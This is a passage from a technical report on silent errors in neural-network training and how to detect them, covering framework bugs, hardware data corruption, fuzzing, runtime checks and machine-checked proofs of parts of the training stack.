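where g · g′ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The loss falls whenever this sum is positive, which is true if g and g′ point less than 90 degrees apart. That leaves room for very large errors. If one layer receives no updates at all, g′ is the same as g except for some zeros, and the sum is still positive. If one layer's gradient is eight times too large, the sum is positive again, though the step may then be too big for the approximation to hold.

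*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's system for checking the training of language models, reports an error of that second sort. In one setup that split the layers of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight GPUs, the software summed a gradient across the GPUs twice, so some weights received eight times the correct gradient.

They also found a much larger error in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. When one framework loaded the model, it swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices in every layer's "experts", which are parts of the network that handle different inputs. The matrices were square, so no size check failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. Giving equal probability to each of gpt-oss's roughly 200,000 word fragments would produce a loss of about 12, so the damaged model was worse than random guessing. Training still brought the loss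 down, and the run passed Plumbline's checks for stable training. An AI agent found the mistake by reading the code that converts the weights.

An experienced developer would probably have questioned a loss of 17. Most silent errors give a much weaker signal, and developers have many other explanations for a disappointing loss curve, such as a poor step size or bad data.

### Frozen weights on an Apple GPU

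Simon was training a small two-layer network on a MacBook when the loss stopped falling too early. Assuming the mistake was hers, she spent days adjusting settings and rewriting the loss function. Then she looked at the weights and found that the second layer, the decoder, was learning, but the weights of the first layer, the encoder, had not changed at all since the start.

The cause was a combination of three things. First, Simon had set the encoder's starting weights to a copy of the decoder's with rows and columns swapped. PyTorch makes such a swap by changing the instructions for finding each number, without rearranging memory, so the encoder's weights were stored in a different order from the decoder's.

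She was also using Adam, a popular alternative to the simple update rule. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Leaving out some corrections for the first steps, the update is

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam stored m and v in the same unusual order as the weights.

Finally, two of the PyTorch operations that Adam uses had a bug on Apple GPUs. When the destination was stored in an unusual order, they computed the right answer but wrote it to temporary memory and never copied it back, so v stayed at zero and the weight update was also lost.

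Simon worked backwards from the symptom:

1. The encoder's gradients were large and looked normal, so the backward pass was working.
2. The simple update rule changed the encoder's weights, but Adam did not.
3. Adam's v was exactly zero for the encoder, although m was not. With the largest m at about 196,000, the formula should have produced an enormous step of about 20 billion, yet nothing moved.
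4. Switching to 64-bit numbers fixed the problem, which suggested a rounding error. But Apple's GPU does not support 64-bit numbers, so she had also moved the program to the CPU. With 32-bit numbers on the CPU, it worked too.
5. She compared the properties of the two layers, found that their memory layouts differed, and rearranged the encoder's weights. Training then worked on the GPU.

PyTorch 2.4 fixed both operations. macOS 15 handles these layouts itself, so whether a user encountered the bug also depended on the operating system. In PyTorch 2.10, operations that generate random numbers still had the same fault on older versions of macOS.

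A team that compared every gradient with an independent calculation would have missed this defect, because the gradients were correct. A test of Adam on normally stored weights would have passed too. The team would have needed to test the update step with the encoder's actual memory layout, or simply check that every layer changed. Few companies would train an aircraft network on a laptop, though, and Apple's GPU code is newer and less mature than NVIDIA's.

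### Diverging copies in BLOOM-176B

A similar problem occurred in a much more expensive run, the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. Hugging Face and its partners trained it between March and July 2022. The run used 384 NVIDIA A100 GPUs and took about three and a half months, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*.

The weights did not fit on one GPU, so the developers split most layers across several. They kept a full copy of some small layers on each GPU, because the memory saved by splitting them would not have justified the extra communication. These copies have to stay identical, so every GPU must apply the same update to them.

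The developers used an optimizer, the code that applies the updates, from the DeepSpeed library. It included gradient clipping, a common safeguard that scales the gradients down when their overall size exceeds a limit. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a logic bug made the optimizer clip the gradients of the copied layers only on the first GPU, so the copies slowly diverged. If the overall size was four times the limit, for example, the first GPU would use a quarter of the gradient and the others would use all of it.

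The training run didn't crash, and the loss looked normal. Each GPU kept using its own copy of the small layers, and the rest of the network presumably adapted to the differences. The damage would appear only when someone merged the pieces into a single model, which can hold only one version of each small layer. The developers found the error by chance after 10 days, while investigating something else. They needed nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage.

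To measure the effect, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. A team that tested only the merged model might well accept the higher loss, because it would have no correct model for comparison.

### Correct operations, wrong training run

Training can also go wrong when every operation is correct but the program combines them badly. In October 2024, Hugging Face fixed an error of this kind in Transformers, its widely used library of models.

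Developers often use gradient accumulation, which splits a large batch into parts that fit in memory, computes a gradient for each part and combines the gradients. Suppose one part contains 10 words with a total loss of 20, and another contains 90 words with a total loss of 90. The average loss per word is 110 / 100 = 1.1. The faulty code averaged each part first, which gives 2 and 1, and then averaged those to get 1.5. Although every addition and division was right and the model still learned, each word in the short part counted nine times as much as each word in the long one.

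An image classifier with one label per picture would avoid this error if all the parts were the same size. But the example weakens the argument, which a team might use to qualify a framework, that tests of the individual operations show the whole run is correct. Someone also has to check the formula that joins the operations.

Rounding can cause similar problems. Wen and colleagues tested a run that stored its weights in bfloat16, a format with only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A typical update was around 0.000005, so a weight of 0.02 would round back to its old value. In one training step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same, while the loss looked normal.

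### How common silent errors are

In 2021, Tambon and colleagues carried out the first study of silent bugs in frameworks. They went through 1,168 closed reports about Keras, TensorFlow's simpler programming layer, and found 77 silent bugs that they could reproduce. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) notes that Hong and colleagues have since studied similar bugs in PyTorch. According to Wen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled 1,000 fixed bugs from four frameworks and found that 24.3% gave wrong results without a crash.

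More recent figures suggest that PyTorch's compiler is a weak spot. Between April 2024 and April 2025, PyTorch's developers marked 296 bug reports as high priority. Li and colleagues found that 138 of these concerned the compiler. Of those 138, 57 described wrong outputs and 58 described crashes. One compiler bug stopped the language model OLMo from converging in training.

They also examined 116 confirmed bugs of this type in detail. The largest group, with 25 cases, involved operations that change an array in place. The compiler sometimes failed to account for two names referring to the same memory, so a change made under one name did not appear under the other. Five bugs came from the settings of other tools. For example, PyTorch set the C++ compiler GCC to use "unsafe" mathematical shortcuts that the uncompiled version did not use.

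In September 2025 Anthropic reported a comparable problem in Google's XLA compiler. A bug sometimes made an operation return the wrong candidates for a model's next word. The error came and went with unrelated changes, such as which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. It affected a service for users, not a training run, but such an error would be just as hard to find in training.

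The framework is only one source of silent errors. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, and the causes were spread as follows:

| Where the cause lay | Share of the 88 errors |
|---|---|
| The user's own code | 32% |
| Framework | 32% |
| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware, including drivers | 12% |
| Compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

A framework without defects would still leave the third that came from users' own code. In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems in three frameworks for training language models. 32 of them were silent, and 27 of them lay in other software that the frameworks depend on. These frameworks were training newly released models with unfamiliar kinds of layers, so a plain image network on well-used code should have fewer problems.

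None of these numbers gives the chance that a particular training run contains a silent error. The bug reports cover only errors that somebody noticed, and people are least likely to notice silent errors.

### What fuzzers find and miss

Developers can use a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates large numbers of test cases, to look for bugs before users encounter them. A fuzzer can easily detect a crash, but to detect a silent error it needs a way to tell when an output is wrong. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test can do this, because the correct result depends on the function, the data and the surrounding calls.

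The usual solution is differential testing, which runs the same calculation in two ways and compares the results. Most fuzzers for PyTorch's compiler generate a small network, run it with and without the compiler, and report a bug if the outputs differ by more than rounding should cause.

Li and colleagues measured how well five fuzzers find silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler. They ran the fuzzers on versions of PyTorch containing 77 known silent bugs. A fuzzer counted as finding a bug if one of its test cases failed before the developers' fix and passed after it.

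| Fuzzer | How it makes test cases | Bugs found, out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| NNSmith (2022) | Builds networks from fixed rules | 4 |
| NeuRI (2023) | Builds networks from rules that it infers | 12 |
| WhiteFox (2024) | Uses a language model that reads the compiler's code | 12 |
| DeepConstr (2024) | Uses a language model to work out valid inputs | 6 |
| Opera (2025) | Reuses tests from existing libraries | 4 |
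| All five together | | 26 |

The fuzzers did best on errors in single operations. They found none of the 15 bugs in the step that turns a Python program into a graph. Some of these bugs, like the repeated fives, appear only if the tester runs the program several times. Others need features the fuzzers never generate.

Of the 16 bugs in individual operations or their combinations that every fuzzer missed, 13 were in operations that at least one fuzzer had run, but not with the inputs needed to trigger the bug, such as extreme values or unusual settings. The aviation standards rely on coverage, but tests that execute every statement, as TQL-3 requires, could miss the same bugs.

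Li and colleagues then built their own tool, AlignGuard, which uses a language model to analyze past bugs and change existing tests to resemble those bugs. It found 23 new silent bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. This is impressive for a prototype, but it also suggests that many such bugs had gone undetected.

Differential testing cannot find an error that both versions share. Wen and colleagues report that a newer fuzzer, TransFuzz, found 31 silent bugs, and that comparing CPU results with GPU results would have missed 30 of them. A team planning to check its GPU training against PyTorch on a CPU should instead check it against a separately written program.

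### Checks on a real training run

Fuzzers test small artificial programs. Other tools check the actual training program, either while it runs or in a short trial beforehand.

TrainCheck, built by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, infers rules from example programs that people believe to be correct, then checks whether a training run breaks them. One rule is that an update step should change the model's weights. Another is that layers copied across GPUs should stay identical. When the researchers reproduced the BLOOM bug, the second rule exposed it in the third training step, immediately after clipping first took effect. The first rule might have caught Simon's frozen encoder just as quickly if applied to each layer.

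In tests, TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one step. Methods that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size for anomalies detected only two. TrainCheck missed one error that stopped training too early and another that damaged the saved model, because it does not track every variable in a program. Its false alarm rate was below 2% when it inferred rules from five or six similar programs, and it typically slowed training by less than 2% on realistic workloads.

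It has larger gaps than one would expect from the score. It does not work with PyTorch's compiler, and it cannot check what happens inside code below the Python level, including the GPU kernels. It also records a fingerprint of each array instead of its values, so it can detect whether two arrays are identical but not whether a gradient is slightly wrong.

**TTrace** (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs one training step on several GPUs and the same step on a single GPU, where the program is simpler and less likely to contain mistakes. It then compares the intermediate results of each layer.

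The two runs add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ even without a bug. To estimate how much difference to expect, TTrace repeats the single-GPU run with tiny random changes to the input, about the size of one rounding error, and records how much each intermediate result changes. If the multi-GPU run differs by far more than this, TTrace reports a bug.

TTrace found all 11 known bugs that the researchers had reproduced in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and a related library, and three new ones. For one of the known bugs, a 3% difference in the loss appeared only after 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, while TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds.

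These bugs were easy to distinguish from rounding. In the two that were plotted, the error was about 100 times the rounding unit, or tens of per cent in bfloat16. The kernel that skips three of 900 image positions would be harder to detect. If the products all had similar sizes and the same sign, the gradient would be about 0.3% too small, which is less than the bfloat16 rounding unit. TTrace would then need a run in 32-bit numbers to detect the error.

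Plumbline checks more of the process, from data preparation to export of the finished model. It checks each part against a reference that does not come from the code under test. Where only one answer is correct, as when reloading a saved model, it requires an exact match. For gradients, it compares the framework's results with those of the model's original code, run in 32-bit arithmetic on a CPU, and reports an error if they differ by more than four times the measured noise.

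The limit of four times the noise seems to work, but with little margin. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, correct code stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise, and the smallest known defect that failed the check reached 4.35. Comparison with a reference was the first check to catch 29 of the 32 silent problems. At least half of the 32 occurred in runs that passed the checks for stable training.

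| Tool | When it reports an error | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five compiler fuzzers | Compiled and uncompiled outputs differ | 26 of 77 known bugs | Errors that need repeated runs or unusual inputs |
| TrainCheck | The run breaks a rule inferred from good programs | 18 of 20 known errors | Errors in kernels and compiled code, small numerical errors |
| TTrace | A multi-GPU step differs from a single-GPU step by more than rounding explains | 11 of 11 known bugs, 3 new ones | Errors that both versions share or that need many steps |
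| Plumbline | Part of the run differs from an independent reference | 61 problems, 32 of them silent | Errors in the reference if the framework uses the same code |

TrainCheck and TTrace were scored mostly on errors that had already been found and explained, so the scores probably overstate how well the tools would catch unknown ones. The runway-sign team could still borrow from all of them. Before a long run, it could compare one step's gradients with those from a separately written CPU program, using TTrace's method to set the tolerance. It could then check that the update changed every layer by the amount the formula gives, and that a saved model reloads with exactly the same bits. These checks would have caught Simon's bug within minutes if the team had run them on the same kind of machine, with the same memory layout, as the real run.

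## Hardware faults that raise no alarm

A GPU can produce wrong numbers without crashing or giving a warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. A check before a long run has a good chance of finding a software mistake, because the mistake is there every time the program runs. But a GPU can pass the same check and start to miscalculate days later.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes silent data corruption from two hardware failures that are easier to deal with. In a crash, the program stops. In a detected but unrecoverable error, the hardware or software finds the problem and ends the program before the error can spread. Both delay training, but neither leaves a wrong number in the weights.

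A software bug normally appears on every machine with the same software and type of chip, whereas a hardware fault stays with one chip. The two are still easy to confuse. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspected a GPU. In one case a GPU corrupted an array during training, and the program later stopped at a correct piece of code with an error about mismatched array sizes.

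### Why chips miscalculate

Data-centre GPUs protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC). The hardware stores a few check bits with each block of data and uses them to repair a single flipped bit when it reads the block back. ECC cannot detect a number that was already wrong before it reached the memory. If a faulty arithmetic unit multiplies 3 by 5 and gets 14, the hardware stores 14 with the correct check bits for 14.

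Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found nothing unusual in the defective GPUs' ECC counts, clock speeds or temperatures. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU at ByteDance that changed one bit of a stored number without triggering ECC memory protection.

Some chips leave the factory with badly formed transistors but pass the manufacturer's tests and fail only after weeks of use, while others wear out. In the cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, 25% of the faults appeared in tests before deployment and 40% about a year after it. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. The study included only 23 defective GPUs, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that testing a GPU only when it arrives is not enough.

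Voltage and temperature matter because a circuit has to finish its work before the next clock tick. A lower voltage slows the transistors, and if a signal arrives late, the next circuit may read the wrong bit. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists aggressive voltage and frequency settings, hidden defects and ageing as common causes of faults that persist or come and go.

Cosmic rays and other particles can also flip a bit in a healthy chip, but they seem to be a minor cause of silent corruption. ZenML's *LLMOps database* summarises research by Meta that put silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for cosmic rays. Researchers have deliberately flipped bits in GPU memory, so sabotage is also possible.

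### The discovery in ordinary data centres

Engineers long treated silent corruption mainly as a radiation problem. In 2021, Meta (then Facebook) and Google reported that defective processors were causing it in their data centres. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports hundreds of faulty CPUs among hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines.

Engineers traced one case of missing files to a single processor core. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, the core always returned 0, though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². A program used this calculation to work out the size of compressed files. When the result was 0, the program treated the file as empty and did not write it to the database, and the machine's logs showed nothing wrong.

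Google's *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) called such processors "mercurial cores". According to Reid's summary of that paper (2021), which has the same title, both companies were seeing a few per several thousand machines.

### What faulty hardware does to training

Large training runs soon produced similar reports. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Silent data corruption caused 6 of them, compared with 72 for GPU memory and 54 for software bugs, but this count excludes any corruption that nobody noticed.

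In a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 of 678 interruptions came from numerical problems or silent corruption. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the failures Meta had to resolve on its AMD GPUs, so the problem isn't limited to NVIDIA's chips.

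Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, used real defective hardware to test what an unnoticed fault does to a model, which incident records do not show. They took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data with bitwise reproducible software, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

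To measure the damage in a single step, researchers copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every update. The worst gradient error was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient, which is small enough for the loss to keep falling.

Ma and colleagues then let the errors build up. During training from scratch, the loss curves on all 15 faulty machines looked identical to those on healthy machines, but the weights drifted away from the healthy ones. On one machine, the weights began to diverge only after 450 steps, but then did so quickly. The drift was about equally fast on most machines, however often they made errors. Ma and colleagues concluded that an error mainly nudges training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss then drives the weights further apart.

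Fine-tuning an existing language model on six question-answering tasks gave more mixed results. Most of the models from faulty machines were about as accurate as those from healthy machines, but two, both from the same machine, got every test question wrong. For one of these two, the loss had jumped near the end of training, with no time left to recover. Excluding those two models, shuffling the training data differently changed more answers than faulty hardware did on five of the six tasks.

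A runway-sign team would notice if a fault left its detector missing every sign. If the fault only sent training down a different path, the detector would be no worse on average than one trained from different random starting weights. But the study measured overall accuracy, so it does not rule out damage to a small group of inputs, such as frosted signs. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, found that the effect was closely related to how stable training was, so it may also vary between training runs.

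Developers can't rely on obviously invalid numbers to reveal a fault. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number" (NaN).

### How likely a fault is in a small run

The best available rate comes from Lei and colleagues, who added automatic checks to ByteDance's training jobs. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the checks found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure. At that rate,

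expected incidents = number of GPUs × hours × 18 / 35,000,000

| Training run | GPU-hours | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs for 5 days | 960 | 0.0005 |
| 64 GPUs for 2 weeks | 21,504 | 0.01 |
| 16,000 GPUs for 54 days | 20.7 million | 11 |

The run in the last row is about the size of the one in the Llama 3 record, which lists 6 incidents, so the two sources roughly agree. A small safety-critical network might need only the run in the first row, which has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of an incident, so a team could train such networks for years without encountering one.

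The true risk may well be higher. ByteDance applied some of its checks to only a sample of the calculations, and it had already removed the GPUs that failed its stress tests. A small company may not test its GPUs at all. The average is also misleading, because most GPUs are fine and a few make errors repeatedly. If one GPU in a thousand is defective, as Meta's figure suggests, the chance that a set of eight includes a defective one is about 0.8%. A company that trained all its candidate models on such a set could get errors in every model.

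A faulty GPU also matters more in a small run. When each GPU processes its own share of the batch, the update uses the average of the GPUs' gradients. A single GPU contributes an eighth of that average in a run with eight GPUs and very little in a run with thousands, although one very large error can ruin the average in either case. Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one faulty machine, so in this respect their experiment is closer to a small safety-critical run than to the training of Llama 3.

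The corruption would make a product unsafe only if it made the network worse in a way that matters and the tests missed it, so none of these figures is the chance of an unsafe product.

### Screening the machines

The obvious defence is to find bad GPUs before using them. Meta (2025) runs short tests whenever a machine is out of service for maintenance, which covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. The cloud provider in the study by Ma and colleagues also runs a small training job on each new machine and compares the output with known correct values.

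Zheng and colleagues found that standard screening tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines with known faults and found faults in only two of them. All eight had passed stress tests before ByteDance put them into service, so these were unusually difficult cases.

Many faults appear only when the hardware performs certain operations on certain numbers. One GPU got matrix products wrong only when the inputs were in particular ranges. Even with the right inputs, a fault may not appear every time. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. If each run has a 1 in 50 chance of going wrong, a tester would need about 228 runs for a 99% chance of seeing the fault.

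The team's own training program is probably the most useful test, because it uses the operations and numbers that the team's training depends on. Salpekar and colleagues use a similar test at Meta. They run the same deterministic training job on many machines and look for any machine whose saved weights differ from the rest.

### Repeating the calculation on another machine

If training is bitwise reproducible, a team can also check the run itself by repeating steps on a second machine and comparing the results bit by bit. The second machine should have different GPUs, because a faulty GPU could reproduce the same wrong answer. All the hardware faults that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same devices, and some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied made an error every time they repeated the work.

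A large run is too expensive to repeat in full, so ByteDance repeats steps only after something suspicious happens, such as a jump in the loss. Its engineers split the cluster in half, give both halves the same data, and compare short fingerprints of the results at a few points in the network. This narrows the search to a small group of GPUs, and a more detailed comparison then finds the faulty one.

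A small team can train the whole network twice, on separate machines. For the run with eight GPUs, the second run takes another 960 GPU-hours. The team could save the weights every thousand steps on both machines and compare them. If they differed, the team could go back to the last matching save and repeat the steps on a third machine to find out which of the first two was wrong.

Two matching runs are strong evidence against random hardware faults during training, but both runs use the same prepared data. Suppose a CPU with the fault Facebook found prepared the photographs of runway signs and dropped some of them. Both runs would train on the incomplete set and produce identical weights. To catch the fault, the team would also have to repeat the data preparation on a different machine.

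### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

A computer can check a matrix product C = AB with much less work than computing the product takes. It picks a vector r (a single column of numbers) and compares A(Br) with Cr, which are equal if C is correct. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, and checking it takes about 50 million.

Suppose that

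A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but a faulty GPU returns 58 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), the check goes like this:

1. Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
2. A(Br) = (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93)
3. Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 58) = (41, 101)

The second entries differ by 8, so there is an error in the second row of C.

When every entry of r is 1, Cr contains the sum of each row of C, called a checksum, and errors in the same row can cancel out. If the GPU also returned 35 instead of 43, the second row would still add up to 93 and the check would pass. A random r makes this unlikely. With r = (1, 3), A(Br) is (85, 193) but Cr is (85, 209), so the check fails. If the computer picks each entry of r at random from k different values, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/k, because once the other entries are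 fixed, at most one value of the remaining entry can make the errors in a row cancel.

#### What rounding does to the check

Because of rounding, A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even on a healthy GPU, so the check needs a tolerance, which can hide small errors.

The problem is severe in bfloat16. Near 1,000, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart, so storing an output can change it by up to 2. In a row of 4,096 such outputs, the rounding errors would typically add up to about 70, which would hide the error of 8 in the example. With 32-bit outputs, they would add up to only about 0.001.

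Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines. In bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines. In 32-bit arithmetic, it flagged errors frequently on only one faulty machine. They suggest that many errors were smaller than the check's tolerance or happened outside the matrix products. The check may also have made the faults rarer, because it slowed the chips and these faults are more common under heavy load.

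Lei and colleagues found a way to use checksums with bfloat16. The GPU's matrix units add up the products in 32-bit precision and round only the final result, so the researchers' program computes the checksum from the 32-bit numbers before they are rounded. In their tests, it could detect errors about 10,000 times smaller than a checksum of the rounded outputs could. When a difference looks suspicious, the program repeats that part of the calculation and reports a fault only if the bits of the two results differ.

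This method requires changes to the kernel that computes the product. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that most matrix products in training run in closed vendor libraries, which outsiders cannot change in this way. A team would have to write its own kernels, for example with CUTLASS.

Checksums also miss faults in other operations. ByteDance catches some of these by comparing intermediate results that the program computes twice. To save memory, training programs commonly discard these results after the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass, and the two versions should be identical bit for bit. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other 6. All the checks together slowed training by 0.86%.

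*TrainSDC* (2026) combines partial recomputation with a test for unusual values. On two small language models, the method raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps. It caught about 80% to 85% of injected faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers at once, but only about 40% of those that corrupted 10. A team with the resources to train its network twice would also catch the small errors, as long as those errors changed the weights.

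## Proving parts of the stack correct

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets a written specification, detailed enough for another program to check every step. Such a proof can cover every input, while repeated runs, checksums and fuzzers cover only the calculations that someone runs.

Developers build these proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (the new name of Coq), which combines a programming language, a language for stating theorems and tools for constructing proofs. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, give a small example. The softplus function is log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes its gradient as 1/(1 + eˣ). A test at x = 0 would pass, because the correct answer there is ½ and so is the programmer's. To prove the formula for every x, the programmer has the proof assistant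 apply the rules of calculus, which leaves this equation to prove:

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

The two sides are equal only at x = 0, so no proof exists. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written.

A small program, the checker, verifies the finished proof. Nobody needs to read the proof or trust its author, which is convenient now that AI writes many of them. But people still have to trust several other things, which together make up the trusted base:

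- the checker and the axioms. Selsam and colleagues point out that the axiom x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not zero, is enough to prove that 0 = 1.
- the specification, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is worthless
- any model of things outside the program, such as the processor
- any unproved tool that turns the proved program into one that runs

The proof checker is probably the safest of these. Lean (2026) lists several independent checkers for Lean's proofs, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a disagreement between them would expose a bug. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use proof in place of some reviews and tests, but they have to justify the proof's assumptions.

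### CompCert and seL4 as yardsticks

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that, if it compiles a program successfully, the resulting assembly code does only what the C source permits. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years over five years. The proof does not cover the parser, the assembler or the linker. CompCert's developers also did not prove the code that assigns values to the processor's registers correct, but a small program that has been proved correct checks that code's output each time the compiler runs.

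The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for it. This took roughly 11 person-years, not counting the time they spent on proof tools. At that rate, proving a framework of 2.5 million lines correct, a rough estimate of TensorFlow's size in 2021, would take more than 3,000 person-years. Researchers have therefore mostly proved selected parts of the training stack correct.

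### Gradients

Selsam and colleagues built a small training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved that its gradients are correct. Certigrad allows random steps inside the network, so the theorem is about averages:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the computational graph, θ the weights and X the values at the graph's nodes. E is the average over the random steps, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and bprop is the program for the backward pass. In a network without random steps, the theorem reduces to the claim that the backward pass computes the gradient of the loss.

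The theorem has four preconditions: the graph must be well formed, the necessary gradients must exist, the necessary integrals must exist, and swapping the order of gradients and integrals must be valid. The researchers found that they needed the last two only when they replaced their first, careless axioms with sound ones. They also wrote a program that proves that a particular network meets the conditions. While working on the proof, they found two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores results for reuse.

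The theorem is about real numbers. To run Certigrad, Selsam and colleagues replaced these with floating-point numbers, which they concede "technically invalidates the specification". They also replaced the matrix operations with Eigen, an optimised open-source library, and assumed that it computes the same functions. The theorem would therefore not rule out a kernel that skips three of 900 image positions, because the kernel would be part of such a library. On two CPU cores, Certigrad took only 7% longer than TensorFlow for each pass through the MNIST images.

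*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) covers many more kinds of network, with a programming style like PyTorch's. It proves that if the gradient rule for each operation is correct, the backward pass is correct for any graph built from those operations. A team that adds an operation then has to prove only that operation's rule. ReLU presumably fails the condition at exactly zero, where it has no derivative, so a team would still have to state which gradient it uses there.

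TorchLean also defines 32-bit arithmetic explicitly, so a developer can use the same graph with real numbers for a proof or with 32-bit numbers for a run. But George and colleagues treat GPU kernels as interfaces to unverified code. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* explains that the GPU version uses NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS library, so the matrix products are still outside the proof, as they were in Certigrad nine years earlier.

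Another Lean project combines proofs with tests. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* (2026) has 48 gradient theorems for layers, operators and whole networks, but no proof that IREE, the compiler that turns the program into code for the hardware, is correct. The project therefore accepts a gradient from the hardware only if three independent checks agree. One changes the inputs slightly and measures the change in the output, another repeats the calculation in Google's JAX framework, and the third compares results from a CPU, a GPU and the NumPy library.

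Proving that gradients are computed correctly would not have prevented the bug that froze Simon's encoder, because its gradients were correct. PyTorch lost the weight updates in a later step because of how the weights were stored in memory.

### Graph rewrites

Compilers such as Google's XLA replace parts of a computational graph with faster equivalents. XLA's algebraic simplifier contains hundreds of rewrite rules for doing this, which its developers check with ordinary tests. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible rule that is correct for lists but wrong for matrices, so tests on lists alone would miss the error. The left side of the rule keeps the first half of an array along each axis, and the right side keeps every second entry along each axis, starting with the first. Both sides then set to zero every entry whose indices, counting from 0, are all at least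 1. On the list (1, 2, 3, 4), both sides give (1, 0), because only the first entry survives. In a matrix, the last step leaves the whole first row unchanged. If the first row of a 4-by-4 matrix is (1, 2, 3, 4), the first row of the result is (1, 2) on the left side and (1, 3) on the right.

TensorRight proves rules for arrays of any size with any number of axes. For each rule, it computes a number of axes beyond which no new counterexample can appear, then uses an automatic solver to check every case up to that number. Arora and colleagues took 175 rules from XLA, expressed 121 of them in TensorRight's language and proved 115, nearly all within a second.

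Proof also lets developers attempt rules they would otherwise avoid. One XLA rule merges padding around an image into the convolution that follows. XLA's developers excluded most cases with padding between the pixels, writing in a code comment that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a more general rule that covers those cases.

The researchers restated XLA's rules in their own specification language, so the proofs do not cover the C++ code that applies the rules. TensorRight also cannot express operations that depend on how numbers are arranged in memory, and memory layout was part of the cause of Simon's bug.

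### Splitting training across GPUs

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on many GPUs gives the same result as a simpler program for one device. It compares a graph of the single-device program with a graph of the multi-GPU execution plan, which includes every operation in a training step, from the forward pass to the weight update. In three training systems, Lu, Miao and colleagues counted 79 bugs specific to splitting the work across devices.

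A matrix product split across two GPUs shows how such a proof works. Each entry of the product AB is a sum of n products:

(AB)ᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + … + aᵢₙbₙⱼ

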